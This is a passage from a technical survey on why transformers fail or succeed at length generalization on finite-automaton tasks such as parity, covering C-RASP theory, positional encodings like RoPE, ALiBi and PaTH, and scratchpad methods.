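Li and colleagues have stronger evidence for the mechanisms. They ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first permutation, then transferred internal vectors from the first run into the second, a technique called activation patching. If the answer moved back towards the original one, the transferred vectors had influenced it. In deeper layers, the vectors at more of the early positions no longer affected the answer, as expected if later positions had already absorbed the information. In parity-associative models, some transfers restored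 part of the original answer but left its parity wrong, which is causal evidence that the models computed parity separately.

Li and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read states from the model's internal vectors. These classifiers show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The researchers caution that even their combined results are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for the exact algorithms. For sequences beyond the cutoff, they report only the accuracy of the answers, so any claim about which distance or layer fails there is an inference. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths, in which case there may be no single mechanism to extend.

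## Which automata can a fixed-depth transformer extrapolate on?

For some automata, a fixed-depth transformer can use the same solution, with the same weights, at any input length. Transformers trained on these automata often stay accurate on inputs much longer than those seen in training. To describe these automata exactly, researchers have asked which ones a restricted kind of program can simulate.

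### The RASP-L conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) starts from RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP does, and others collect information from earlier positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops or branches.

RASP allows some programs that a transformer could run in principle but would struggle to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a narrower version, RASP-L, in which each line of a program needs at most one transformer layer. All numbers are small integers. A program can compare position numbers and add or subtract one from them, but it can't do other arithmetic on them. For example, it can't halve a position number, because position vectors that support halving on 20 symbols may not support it on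 50.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must solve the task, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

The researchers wrote short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized well on all four. The researchers found no simple program for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers did not generalize on these tasks. Accuracy on parity was no better than guessing for strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

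RASP-L was defined too loosely to prove that a task has no program, even when nobody has found one. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is defined precisely enough for such proofs.

### What a C-RASP program can and cannot do

A C-RASP program applies the same list of definitions at every position in a string, however long the string is. A definition can check the current symbol, combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", count the positions so far where a condition held, add or subtract counts, and compare the results.

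The following program, adapted from *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, checks brackets nested at most two deep, with *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one:

1. *opened* = the number of *a*'s so far
2. *closed* = the number of *b*'s so far
3. *bad* = *opened* − *closed* is below 0 or above 2
4. *errors* = the number of positions so far where *bad* is true
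5. *accept* = *errors* is 0, and *opened* equals *closed*

On the string abbaba, which stands for)()(, it gives these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | b | a |
| *opened* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *closed* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| *opened* − *closed* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| *errors* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *accept* | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

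The string has three brackets of each kind, but the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The program records this error and rejects the string at every later position.

C-RASP has no instruction for taking a remainder, and no combination of its instructions can replace one. On a string of 1s, a check of the current symbol gives the same answer at every position, so the count of positions that pass it either rises by one each time or stays at zero. Sums and differences of such counts also change at a steady rate, so a comparison between them eventually settles on one answer. Once it has settled, a count of the positions where the comparison held also changes at a steady rate. The same reasoning applies to each later definition in the program, so the program's final answer eventually stops changing and can't match parity, which changes with every added 1.

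A C-RASP program can still handle parity up to a fixed limit k by checking whether the number of 1s is 0, 2, 4, and so on. Transformers fail even on this limited task. Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the program's size, which grows in proportion to k. They prove an upper bound on how many training strings are needed, and for this program the bound grows exponentially with k. A program that checks whether there are more than k 1s only has to include the number k, so its bound is polynomial in k. An upper bound cannot prove that parity needs so many examples, but it fits the observed difference between the two tasks.

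### A guarantee for an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP programs can solve. For each length n, the learner sees the correct outputs for every string of up to n/2 symbols. From the transformers that reproduce all of these outputs exactly, it picks one with the lowest, or nearly the lowest, complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty that discourages attention between distant positions that never occur together in training.

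If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of up to n symbols, although the learner has seen only strings of up to half that length. In the proof, the program provides a solution whose score stays below a fixed bound at every n. Only finitely many algorithms score below that bound. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once its data reach that length, so eventually only correct ones are left.

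Real training, by contrast, uses a small sample of strings, may not fit them perfectly, and follows gradients instead of searching for the lowest score. Huang and colleagues name training dynamics, sampling, and the length at which generalization begins as open problems.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can take a limit on the size of C-RASP programs and compute a training length that is always sufficient, even if the programs nest one count inside another only once. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two C-RASP programs agree on every string. That problem is undecidable because C-RASP can encode the question of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can answer in general.

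A computable length does exist for programs that add counts but never subtract them. Training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. These programs match transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) worked out how the number of training strings trades off against their length for such transformers. Below a threshold length, their bound gives no guarantee, however many strings are used. With two symbols and a threshold of 15, the bound requires about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as many strings at the threshold length as it does when the strings are much longer.

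Both positive results cover only automata that never return to a state after leaving it, so they exclude even the bracket checker, which returns to its starting state whenever all the brackets are closed.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't imply that transformers must fail on a task without a C-RASP program when the length only doubles. The evidence that they do fail comes mainly from experiments. The researchers took 17 regular languages (sets of strings that finite automata accept), found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. These programs could also use some information about position. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages with programs, but failed on the other four. A string counted as correct only if every output was right.

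### Which regular languages have a program?

In August 2026, Yang, Veseli and colleagues gave a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a program in C-RASP without positional information. This avoids the slow work of finding a program or a proof for one language at a time. They proved that the regular languages with such a program are exactly those that can be built from bounded-depth bracket languages. They are built as a cascade, where each stage tracks nesting up to a fixed depth and also receives the states of the earlier stages.

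This differs from the Krohn–Rhodes factorization, which breaks solvable semiautomata into memory cells and counters that wrap around. Neither component has a C-RASP program. An automaton can therefore have a constant-depth shortcut at every length even if transformers are not expected to length-generalize on it.

A stage of the cascade can be pictured as a running total to which each symbol adds a fixed whole number, possibly negative. If the automaton can leave a state and return to it, the total must also return to its old value. Otherwise it would drift without limit as the string went round the loop, and comparisons with fixed constants would stop being informative. Three examples show how restrictive this is:

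- **Brackets.** An opening bracket adds 1 and a closing bracket subtracts 1, so the total is the nesting depth. It returns to its old value whenever the automaton does.
- **Parity.** Two 1s bring the automaton back to the same state, so twice the value of a 1 must be zero. The 1 must add nothing, and the total cannot separate odd from even.
- **A memory cell.** Writing *a* when the cell already holds *a* changes nothing, so *a* must add zero. The same goes for *b*, and the total never moves.

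The same reasoning explains a contrast between two similar-looking languages. The first, (ab+bbaa)\*, contains every string made by joining blocks of *ab* and *bbaa* in any order. The second, (ab+aabb)\*, uses blocks of *ab* and *aabb*. Every block has as many *a*'s as *b*'s, so a running total that adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b* returns to zero after every block.

In the second language, this total is 1 both after *a* and after *aab*. These are different states, since another *a* may follow only the first. But a *b* completes the block from either state. Because the symbol, the total at which it is read and the resulting state are the same in both cases, any further running total must also be equal in the two starting states, so no number of stages can distinguish them.

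The first language has a similar pair of states, with a total of −1 after both *b* and *bba*. Here, though, the next symbol must be *b* in the first state and *a* in the second. A second total can therefore separate them by adding 1 for each *b* read when the first total is −1 and subtracting 1 for each *a* read when it is −1. The second total is 0 after *b* and 1 after *bba*. As this analysis predicts, trained transformers length-generalized on (ab+bbaa)\* but not on (ab+aabb)\*.

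The procedure works with the language's syntactic monoid, which consists of the different effects that strings can have on the states of the language's smallest automaton and the rule for combining those effects. Parity has two such effects, "keep" and "flip". The procedure runs in time polynomial in the monoid's size. A monoid can be far larger than its automaton, but Yang, Veseli and colleagues also give a version that works directly on the automaton, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and symbols.

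### A quick test for ruling languages out

There is also a simpler test that every regular language with a C-RASP program must pass. For all elements x and y of its monoid,

(xy^ω)^ω x = (xy^ω)^ω.

Here products run from left to right, so xy means x followed by y. In a finite monoid, the powers m, m², m³, … of any element m eventually repeat, and exactly one element among them equals its own square. That element, written m^ω, is the effect of repeating m a number of times that can be doubled without changing the result.

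For parity, take x to be "flip" and y to be "keep". Keeping twice is the same as keeping once, so y^ω is "keep", and xy^ω is "flip". Two flips cancel, so (xy^ω)^ω is "keep". Parity fails the test because the left side of the equation is then "keep" followed by "flip", which is "flip", while the right side is "keep".

A memory cell's monoid is called the flip-flop monoid, and its elements are "do nothing", "write a" and "write b". Let x be "write a" and y be "write b". Writing the same value twice is the same as writing it once, so y^ω is "write b". A later write overwrites an earlier one, so xy^ω is also "write b", and so is (xy^ω)^ω. Following this with x makes the left side of the equation "write a", while the right side is "write b", so the memory cell fails as well.

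The parity calculation works for any group with more than one element. Let x be an element other than the identity, and y the identity. Repeating x enough times gives the identity, so the equation reduces to x = identity, which is false. The test therefore rules out all such groups, including S5, A5 and counters modulo any number, and every monoid that contains one.

This matches the results of Delétang and colleagues, whose transformers did best on even pairs, the only one of their four regular tasks that can be solved without computing a remainder. A C-RASP program can solve even pairs if it can read the last symbol directly. In *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?*, Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers make persistent errors when recalling the last value written to a memory cell because no C-RASP program exists for that task.

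Passing the test does not guarantee that a program exists. The language (ab+bba)\* passes it, but a running total would have to return to its starting value after both *ab* and *bba*. Then *a* would have to cancel one *b* and also two *b*'s, which is possible only if both letters add zero, so no running total can track the states.

### The experiment on 125 languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages, some from earlier studies and the rest generated systematically. For each language, they trained GPT-2 models without positional encoding to output the automaton's state after every symbol. They drew 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, used 80% for training, and tested the models on strings of up to 500 symbols.

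They also placed a separator after each symbol and asked the model for the state only at the separators. Without this, a model could sometimes read the state off the latest symbol. For instance, it could tell whether a string of *a*'s and *b*'s ends in *b* by looking only at the current position. The same question becomes the memory-cell task if the string may also contain symbols that don't change the state.

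Transformers stayed close to perfect on longer strings if the language had a C-RASP program and failed if it did not. The researchers saw the same pattern in the test described earlier, which used 50 languages and longer training strings. It also held when they used ten times as much training data on 100 of the languages.

How they selected the models affects what this result means. For each language they tried 54 combinations of depth, number of heads, width and learning rate, and up to 24 larger ones if none reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths. Of those that did, they chose the combination with the highest accuracy on the longest test strings. They then trained models with that combination from up to 1,000 new random starting points, stopping once five had reached 100% at the training lengths. The main results show the best of these five.

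This selection makes the failures more convincing, because the researchers looked for settings that worked on long strings and still found none that generalized well on languages without a program. The successes are weaker evidence. They show that at least one of the models tried was suitable, but not that an ordinary training run would find it. Someone with only short strings could not have picked the settings this way.

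Averaging over the five runs gives the same separation between the two groups of languages, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the average doesn't show how often training succeeds, because it excludes runs that scored below 100% at the training lengths, and all five runs use settings chosen for their performance on long strings.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their theory limits transformers to automata that never return to a state after leaving it, and in their experiments transformers failed on languages outside that class. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that only three of the tested languages outside that class had a C-RASP program. Li and Cotterell also used a different task, in which models had to classify whole strings as in the language or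 not.

Both theories may be right at different lengths. In the bracket program, one unclosed bracket in a string of n symbols changes an average over the string by only about 1/n. With fixed precision, rounding must eventually erase that difference, but not necessarily by 500 symbols.

### What the theory leaves open

The exact answer applies only to transformers without positional encoding. For transformers with learned position vectors, the guarantee of Huang and colleagues covers a larger version of C-RASP, in which programs can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns such as every second position. These programs can solve some new tasks, such as telling whether a string of only *a*'s contains an even number of them, because the last position number equals the number of *a*'s. In a string that mixes *a*'s and *b*'s, the position no longer gives the count, and Huang and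 colleagues proved that parity still has no program. The memory cell still has no program either.

No known procedure can decide, for every regular language, whether it belongs to this larger version. The guarantee also doesn't cover positional encodings such as RoPE and ALiBi, so a failure with one of them may fit the pattern but doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theory also assumes that the transformer computes its answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Writing out intermediate states splits one long computation into many short ones, each of which may have a simple program even if the original task has none. Repeating layers removes the limit on depth. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) solves parity this way, by repeating a step that RASP-L can express. Transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can express every regular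 language, but Yang, Veseli and colleagues say it is not yet known which of these languages such transformers length-generalize on.

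## Do other positional encodings repair the failure?

A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols is never trained to use the encoding of position 41. Longer strings contain unfamiliar positions as well as unfamiliar counts, so the transformer could fail on them even if it had learned a sound algorithm. Changing the positional encoding has helped a great deal on some tasks that require finding a particular symbol. On parity, encodings that depend only on position have brought partial gains at best, which is not surprising because the parity of a string doesn't depend on where its 1s are.

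### What happens at a new position

Some transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If no training string reaches position 41, the vector for that position has no effect on the training loss. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that such a vector therefore stays at its random starting value, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. A network that has to use such vectors to find a symbol can only guess.

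Other encodings use a formula that covers every position, but on longer inputs the formula can still produce values that never occurred in training. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each vector by an angle proportional to the position, at a different speed for each pair, so position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. With four pairs and the usual settings, the speeds are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per position. Over a distance of 39, the longest in a string of 40, the first pair makes six full turns but the third rotates by only 0.39 radians. Over a distance of 499, the third pair rotates by almost 5 radians, and most of the angles it passes through never occurred in training.

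Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, tested language models on texts longer than the 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) they were trained on. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. In models with a billion parameters, perplexity between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens exceeded 450 with RoPE but stayed near 19 with two variants, one that drops the slow rotations and one that keeps them within the range seen in training. Unseen positions are therefore a cause of failure, and a different encoding can repair it. However, predicting ordinary text is a weak test of state tracking, because recent words are often enough for a good guess.

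### Shifting the positions or leaving them out

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 128. They added a random whole number between 0 and 400 to all the position numbers in each training batch, so training covered every position in the test strings. Accuracy improved but did not become perfect. The shifts do not change the distances between tokens, which never exceed 39 places in a string of 40, so longer distances were still new at test time.

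They also compared two encodings on the gridworld with nine cells. At the training length, a sinusoidal encoding, which represents positions by waves of different frequencies, performed as well as a simpler one that grows in proportion to the position number. At twice that length, the sinusoidal encoding was significantly worse.

Leaving out the positional encoding helped Liu and colleagues' transformers about as much as shifting the positions. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a transformer with no positional encoding (NoPE) can still work out a token's position. Their construction uses the share of attention that goes to a start marker, much as Chang and Bisk's start symbol supplies the length. The MLP still has to learn to convert that share into a position, so removing the encoding may only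 move the problem to the MLP.

Their test of a larger model is consistent with this. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter NoPE model on 1,024-token sequences, mostly of computer code. On files of 4,000 to 4,250 tokens, its perplexity rose from 2.8 with 1,400 tokens of context to 27 with 1,800.

In their main experiments, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with four encodings on ten tasks, including parity and sums modulo 10. For most tasks, including these two, they trained on lengths 1 to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. NoPE had the best average rank, and T5's relative bias was the best of the four encodings. T5's bias adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens, and uses the same number for all distances beyond a threshold. RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly. The ranks are averaged over very different tasks, such as copying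 and sorting, so a good average rank doesn't mean that an encoding solved parity.

Huang and colleagues found the reverse, with absolute position encodings outperforming NoPE. They attribute the disagreement to the training data, since their models were trained with all the position encodings, while Kazemnejad and colleagues' models were trained with only those for the first positions. NoPE may therefore have done better in that comparison mainly because encodings absent from training hurt performance.

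### Drawing positions at random

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, also included long distances in training. For a training string of n symbols, their method draws n different numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorts them, and uses them as the position numbers. A string of three symbols might have positions 212, 980 and 1,731. Training therefore covers the whole range of positions, although the network can rely only on their order. Test strings get their positions in the same way.

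The experiments reused the tasks and five-layer transformers of Delétang and colleagues, with training lengths of 1 to 40 and test lengths of 41 to 500. Randomization raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points across all 15 tasks. The table shows the best accuracy, in per cent, from 30 runs on the four tasks that finite automata can solve. "Relative" is an older encoding based on the distance between tokens.

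| Task | Chance | None | ALiBi | RoPE | Relative | Randomized RoPE | Randomized relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 50.4 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 20.1 | 24.2 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Cycle navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 73.6 | 58.8 |

Randomized positional encodings solved even pairs, a task where the network has to compare the first and last symbols, however far apart they are. On parity, Ruoss and colleagues tried eleven encodings, and the best run with each scored between 50.3% and 52.6%. Randomization improved cycle navigation, but unreliably. With randomized RoPE, the runs averaged 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points.

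A control experiment helps explain the difference between tasks. When the researchers left the random positions of a sinusoidal encoding unsorted, the network lost all information about the order of the symbols. Accuracy on even pairs fell from 100% to 50.4%, but accuracy on parity only went from 52.6% to 52.2%. Since removing order information barely affected parity, a better way of representing order was unlikely to help.

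Randomizing positions is a problem for methods that depend on exact distances. In the tree method, each layer looks back a fixed number of symbols, such as 64. With random positions, the difference between two position numbers doesn't determine how many symbols lie between them. The average gap between neighbouring symbols' position numbers also shrinks as the string gets longer, from about 50 in a string of 40 symbols to about 4 in a string of 500.

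*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) addresses the same problem of unseen positions by drawing continuous position values instead of whole numbers. The method works with sinusoidal encodings, RoPE and ALiBi.

Randomized positions also contributed to an early success on addition. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and their best run exceeded 98% accuracy on 100-digit numbers. They combined randomized positions with FIRE, an encoding that learns how attention should vary with distance, and they wrote the digits in reverse order and labelled matching digits. All ten runs with different random starting weights were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers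 varied greatly. Changing only the order of the training data also had a large effect.

### Favouring recent symbols

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance. If the penalty is 0.1 per position, a token 50 places back gets e⁻⁵, or less than 1%, of the weight that an equally good match would get at the current position. Very distant tokens therefore have little influence, and the network processes a longer string much as it would a shorter one.

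ALiBi's recency bias suits tasks where the answer depends on recent symbols. For parity, the first bit matters as much as the last, so Liu and colleagues did not expect a recency bias to help unless the network also wrote out its intermediate states. In line with this, ALiBi's best parity run in the table scored 51.7%, and Pert and colleagues' ALiBi transformers also scored at chance. On even pairs, which depends on the first symbol, ALiBi did better than RoPE but much worse than the relative encoding.

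The theory of C-RASP supports the same conclusion. Henry and colleagues describe ALiBi as equivalent to letting a C-RASP program refer to nearby positions. Even with that ability, no C-RASP program can compute parity.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested geometric attention, which favours the nearest matching token. Its best run reached 43.6% on modular arithmetic, well above the other methods in their comparison, but only 52.4% on parity.

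### What remains after the positions are familiar

A positional encoding can make new positions resemble those seen in training and help attention find the right symbol. But it doesn't give the model the remainder for a count that never occurred in training, or add the layers that the tree method needs for longer strings.

Training may also be an obstacle. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that different tasks need different encodings for length generalization, but on parity their transformers failed to fit even the training data. They take this as a sign of an optimization problem, since transformers that compute parity do exist. However, Liu and colleagues' best networks did learn parity at the training length. When a network hasn't learned the task at the training lengths, a score near 50% on longer strings is weak evidence about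 its positional encoding.

### Encodings that carry a state

All the encodings discussed so far give strings of the same length the same position signals (apart from random draws), whatever symbols they contain. *Rational Transductors* (2026) attributes RoPE's failures on algorithmic tasks to this, because an automaton's state depends on which symbols it has read, not just how many. Some newer encodings let each symbol change the signal.

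The best-known example is PaTH, introduced in *PaTH Attention* (2025). In ordinary attention, position i scores an earlier position j by multiplying two vectors, a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ. PaTH puts a product of matrices between them, one for each symbol after j:

score = kⱼᵀ Hⱼ₊₁ Hⱼ₊₂ … Hᵢ qᵢ, where Hₜ = I − βₜ wₜ wₜᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The network computes the direction wₜ (a vector of length one) and the number βₜ, between 0 and 2, from the input at position t. The matrix multiplies the part of a vector that lies along wₜ by 1 − βₜ and leaves the rest unchanged. If βₜ is close to 0, almost nothing changes. If βₜ is close to 2, the part along wₜ changes sign, as in a mirror. When βₜ is exactly 2, the matrix is called a Householder reflection.

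For parity, one direction is enough. Let every 1 have β near 2, which gives a factor of −1, and every 0 have β near 0, which gives a factor of 1. When a position looks back at a marker at the start of the string, the product of these factors is 1 if the number of ones so far is even and −1 if it is odd. For 1011, the calculation goes as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
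| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Product so far | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Parity | odd | odd | even | odd |

The network never needs the count, so an unfamiliar count causes no difficulty. It also doesn't need extra layers for longer strings, since the product inside a single layer already includes every symbol. The same idea extends to permutations, because a reflection can swap two coordinates of a vector. *PaTH Attention* proves that a single layer with two attention heads can solve a problem among the hardest in NC1, the class that contains S5.

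One reason the answer can still depend on length is that β never quite reaches 2. If each symbol's factor has size 0.99 instead of 1, the product shrinks to 0.67 after 40 symbols and to 0.007 after 500. Moving β closer to 2 reduces this loss, but PaTH can become unstable in a common low-precision number format unless β stays safely below 2.

Second, attention to the start marker still weakens as the string grows. Suppose the marker has a score of 5 when the parity is even and −5 when it is odd, and all other tokens score 0. With even parity, the marker's share of attention falls from 79% with 40 other tokens to 23% with 500. With odd parity, it stays close to zero, so the two cases become harder to tell apart.

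*Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) tests a related encoding in which each symbol sets its own rotation, so that a 1 can produce a flip. With this encoding, a one-layer transformer solved parity up to the training length and slightly beyond. That is impressive for one layer, but RNNs and LSTMs stayed correct on strings more than ten times the training length.

*PaTH Attention* tests a memory cell, where the network must recall the last bit written while ignoring irrelevant instructions. When instructions appeared as often as in training, a one-layer RoPE transformer made errors on 6.9% of answers and the PaTH version on none. When 98% of the instructions were irrelevant, the error rates were 40.3% for RoPE and 0.0001% for PaTH. PaTH therefore stayed accurate despite a large change in symbol frequencies, on a task that has no C-RASP program. On A5, PaTH needed fewer layers than the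 alternatives to pass 90% accuracy, but this experiment did not measure length generalization.

The paper's evidence on longer inputs comes from language models with 760 million parameters, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. PaTH's perplexity remained stable up to about 32,000 tokens, while RoPE's rose abruptly beyond the training length. But PaTH's accuracy fell on RULER, a set of long-context tests that includes tracking the values of variables. Its average score dropped from 44.6 at 4,000 tokens to 18.7 at 16,000, while RoPE's dropped from 35.7 to zero.

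*Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) offers an explanation for the stable perplexity. As the transformations accumulate, they divide the context into a near region and a far one, with a boundary that stays fixed as the text gets longer. In the paper's experiments, accumulated learned rotations kept perplexity near its training level up to 16 times the training length, though the theory predicts that performance eventually degrades. If this division is the main reason for PaTH's stability, the result may not carry over to parity, where distant symbols matter as much as near ones.

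A model that can represent the right solution also may not learn it. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies recurrent networks built from similar reflections, which can represent exact solutions for parity and S5. In the usual design, which also adds each input to the hidden state, the trained networks fitted strings of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones.

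## Does writing out the intermediate states repair it?

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes down the automaton's state after every symbol, it can read the last state from its own text instead of working it out from the whole string. These written states form a scratchpad, and writing out reasoning this way is also known as chain of thought. A scratchpad makes each step easy to compute, but transformers that use one often still fail on longer inputs, apparently because they can't find the symbol they need next.

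### One lookup per symbol

For the parity of 1011, the model starts from state 0 and writes four states:

| Step | Last state | Next symbol | State written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each step is one of parity's four transitions, so the model doesn't have to count or compute a remainder. It also needs no extra layers for longer strings, because it runs through all its layers again for each state it writes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, cite earlier proofs that a transformer can represent every finite automaton if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the input's length. These automata include S5, which a fixed number of layers probably can't handle in a single pass.

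Researchers train transformers to track states in three main formats:

| Format | Input | Output | Can the model read its earlier states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | No |
| States predicted at each input token | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1, all in one pass | No |
| States written after the input | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1, one after another | Yes |

The last two formats use the same labels, but the states become part of the model's input only when it writes them out. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with the correct state as a label at every input token, and the models still failed on longer strings, so such labels are not enough on their own.

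### Placing each state next to its symbol

Liu and colleagues also tested a scratchpad that alternates symbols and states. For the input 1011, the model receives 1 **1** 0 **1** 1 **0** 1, with the states in bold, and predicts the final state. It receives the correct states during training but uses its own predictions during testing.

In this format, the last state and the current symbol are always the two most recent tokens. However, the model can ignore the states and apply the same shortcut to the symbols as before. In the experiments, this scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings.

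The researchers then added a recency bias like ALiBi's. This is a softer version of restricting attention to the last state and the current symbol, under which the model would have to update the state step by step.

With both changes, transformers trained on 40-bit strings computed parity perfectly on strings of up to 128 bits. They also computed it perfectly on 40-bit strings when the probability of a one ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, whereas ordinary transformers had failed when the number of ones shifted in this way. Accuracy on longer bracket strings was also perfect. A transformer can therefore learn the iterative solution if the format and the attention both favour it.

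The tests went only to about three times the training length. In practice, a model that receives a complete question also can't insert states between the symbols. It has to write them after the question, when the symbols it needs are further back.

### Writing the states after the input

Anil and colleagues used this more practical format. They fine-tuned LaMDA models on strings of up to about 20 bits, each followed by the running parity after every bit. The models did very well at these lengths but failed on strings of up to 40 bits, much like the models that answered directly.

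The same happened with short computer programs, where the scratchpad repeated the program line by line and added the variable's new value after each line. Once the model had copied a line, the information it needed was close by, but it first had to find the right line to copy.

When a parity string was longer than those in training, even the first few written states were often wrong, so the errors did not come only from small mistakes building up over many steps. Those early states depend on the first few bits in the same way whatever the string's length. Anil and colleagues concluded that attention was not picking out the relevant bit.

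In this format, the distance to that bit depends on the length of the string. If one separator stands between the input and the states, the next bit is always T places before the most recent token, where T is the string's length. The model therefore has to look back 20 places for a 20-bit string and 40 for a 40-bit string.

To test whether unfamiliar distances caused the failures, the researchers added padding so that every example had the same number of tokens and the relevant bit was always equally far away. This also addressed another possible cause, that models trained on short answers learn to stop too early. Padding helped, but the models still had significant trouble with longer strings.

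Next, the researchers hid the tokens that the model didn't need. Suppose the input is 11011 and the model has written the states 1, 0, 0. To write the fourth state, it needs only the fourth bit, which is 1, and the third state, which is 0. They replaced all the other bits and states with blanks, in both training and testing, and the models then generalized perfectly to longer strings. Hiding only the irrelevant bits helped more than hiding only the earlier states.

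This experiment separates finding the symbol from updating the state. With the blanks, the model didn't have to find the symbol, and it updated the state correctly at every length tested. The interleaved scratchpad with a recency bias probably succeeded for the same reason, since it also removed almost all of the searching.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Anil and colleagues had more success when they put a few worked examples in the prompt. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin that a series of people either flip or leave alone. A typical numbered step in the solution was "(3) After Ward flips, coin becomes heads." Given short examples and no fine-tuning, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters often extended the pattern correctly to problems with up to 20 steps.

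Fine-tuning the model with such examples in the prompt improved its accuracy further, and its error rate per step stayed roughly constant. Fine-tuning without examples improved accuracy on short problems but reduced it on the longest ones.

The names and numbers may have helped by giving each step a label that the model can search for. Anil and colleagues did not test this explanation, and instead suggest that fine-tuning with examples works when the model can already do the task reasonably well. On the computer programs, where the original model did poorly, putting examples in the prompt brought no clear benefit after fine-tuning. An unfamiliar wording of the coin problem also led to failures on longer inputs, so worked examples are not a general remedy.

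### The automaton inside the network

Zhang, Du and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-2-style transformers that write the states after the input. They trained the models on three groups with 60 elements each, including A5. With 60 states and 60 symbols, there are 3,600 state-symbol pairs to look up, and each state is the correct next state for 60 of them.

The models appeared to have learned this lookup. Attention heads brought the current symbol to the position of the last written state, and MLPs in the final layers combined the two. The last MLP accounted for 72% of the increase in the score of the correct next state. Two pairs of state and symbol activated nearly the same set of neurons if they led to the same next state, and almost entirely different sets if they didn't.

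Zhang, Du and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last MLP each to a particular state. Their threshold for a match was lenient, although well above what random matches would reach, and only about 15.5% of the neurons matched a state perfectly. The evidence is therefore stronger for separate groups of neurons than for each neuron standing for exactly one state.

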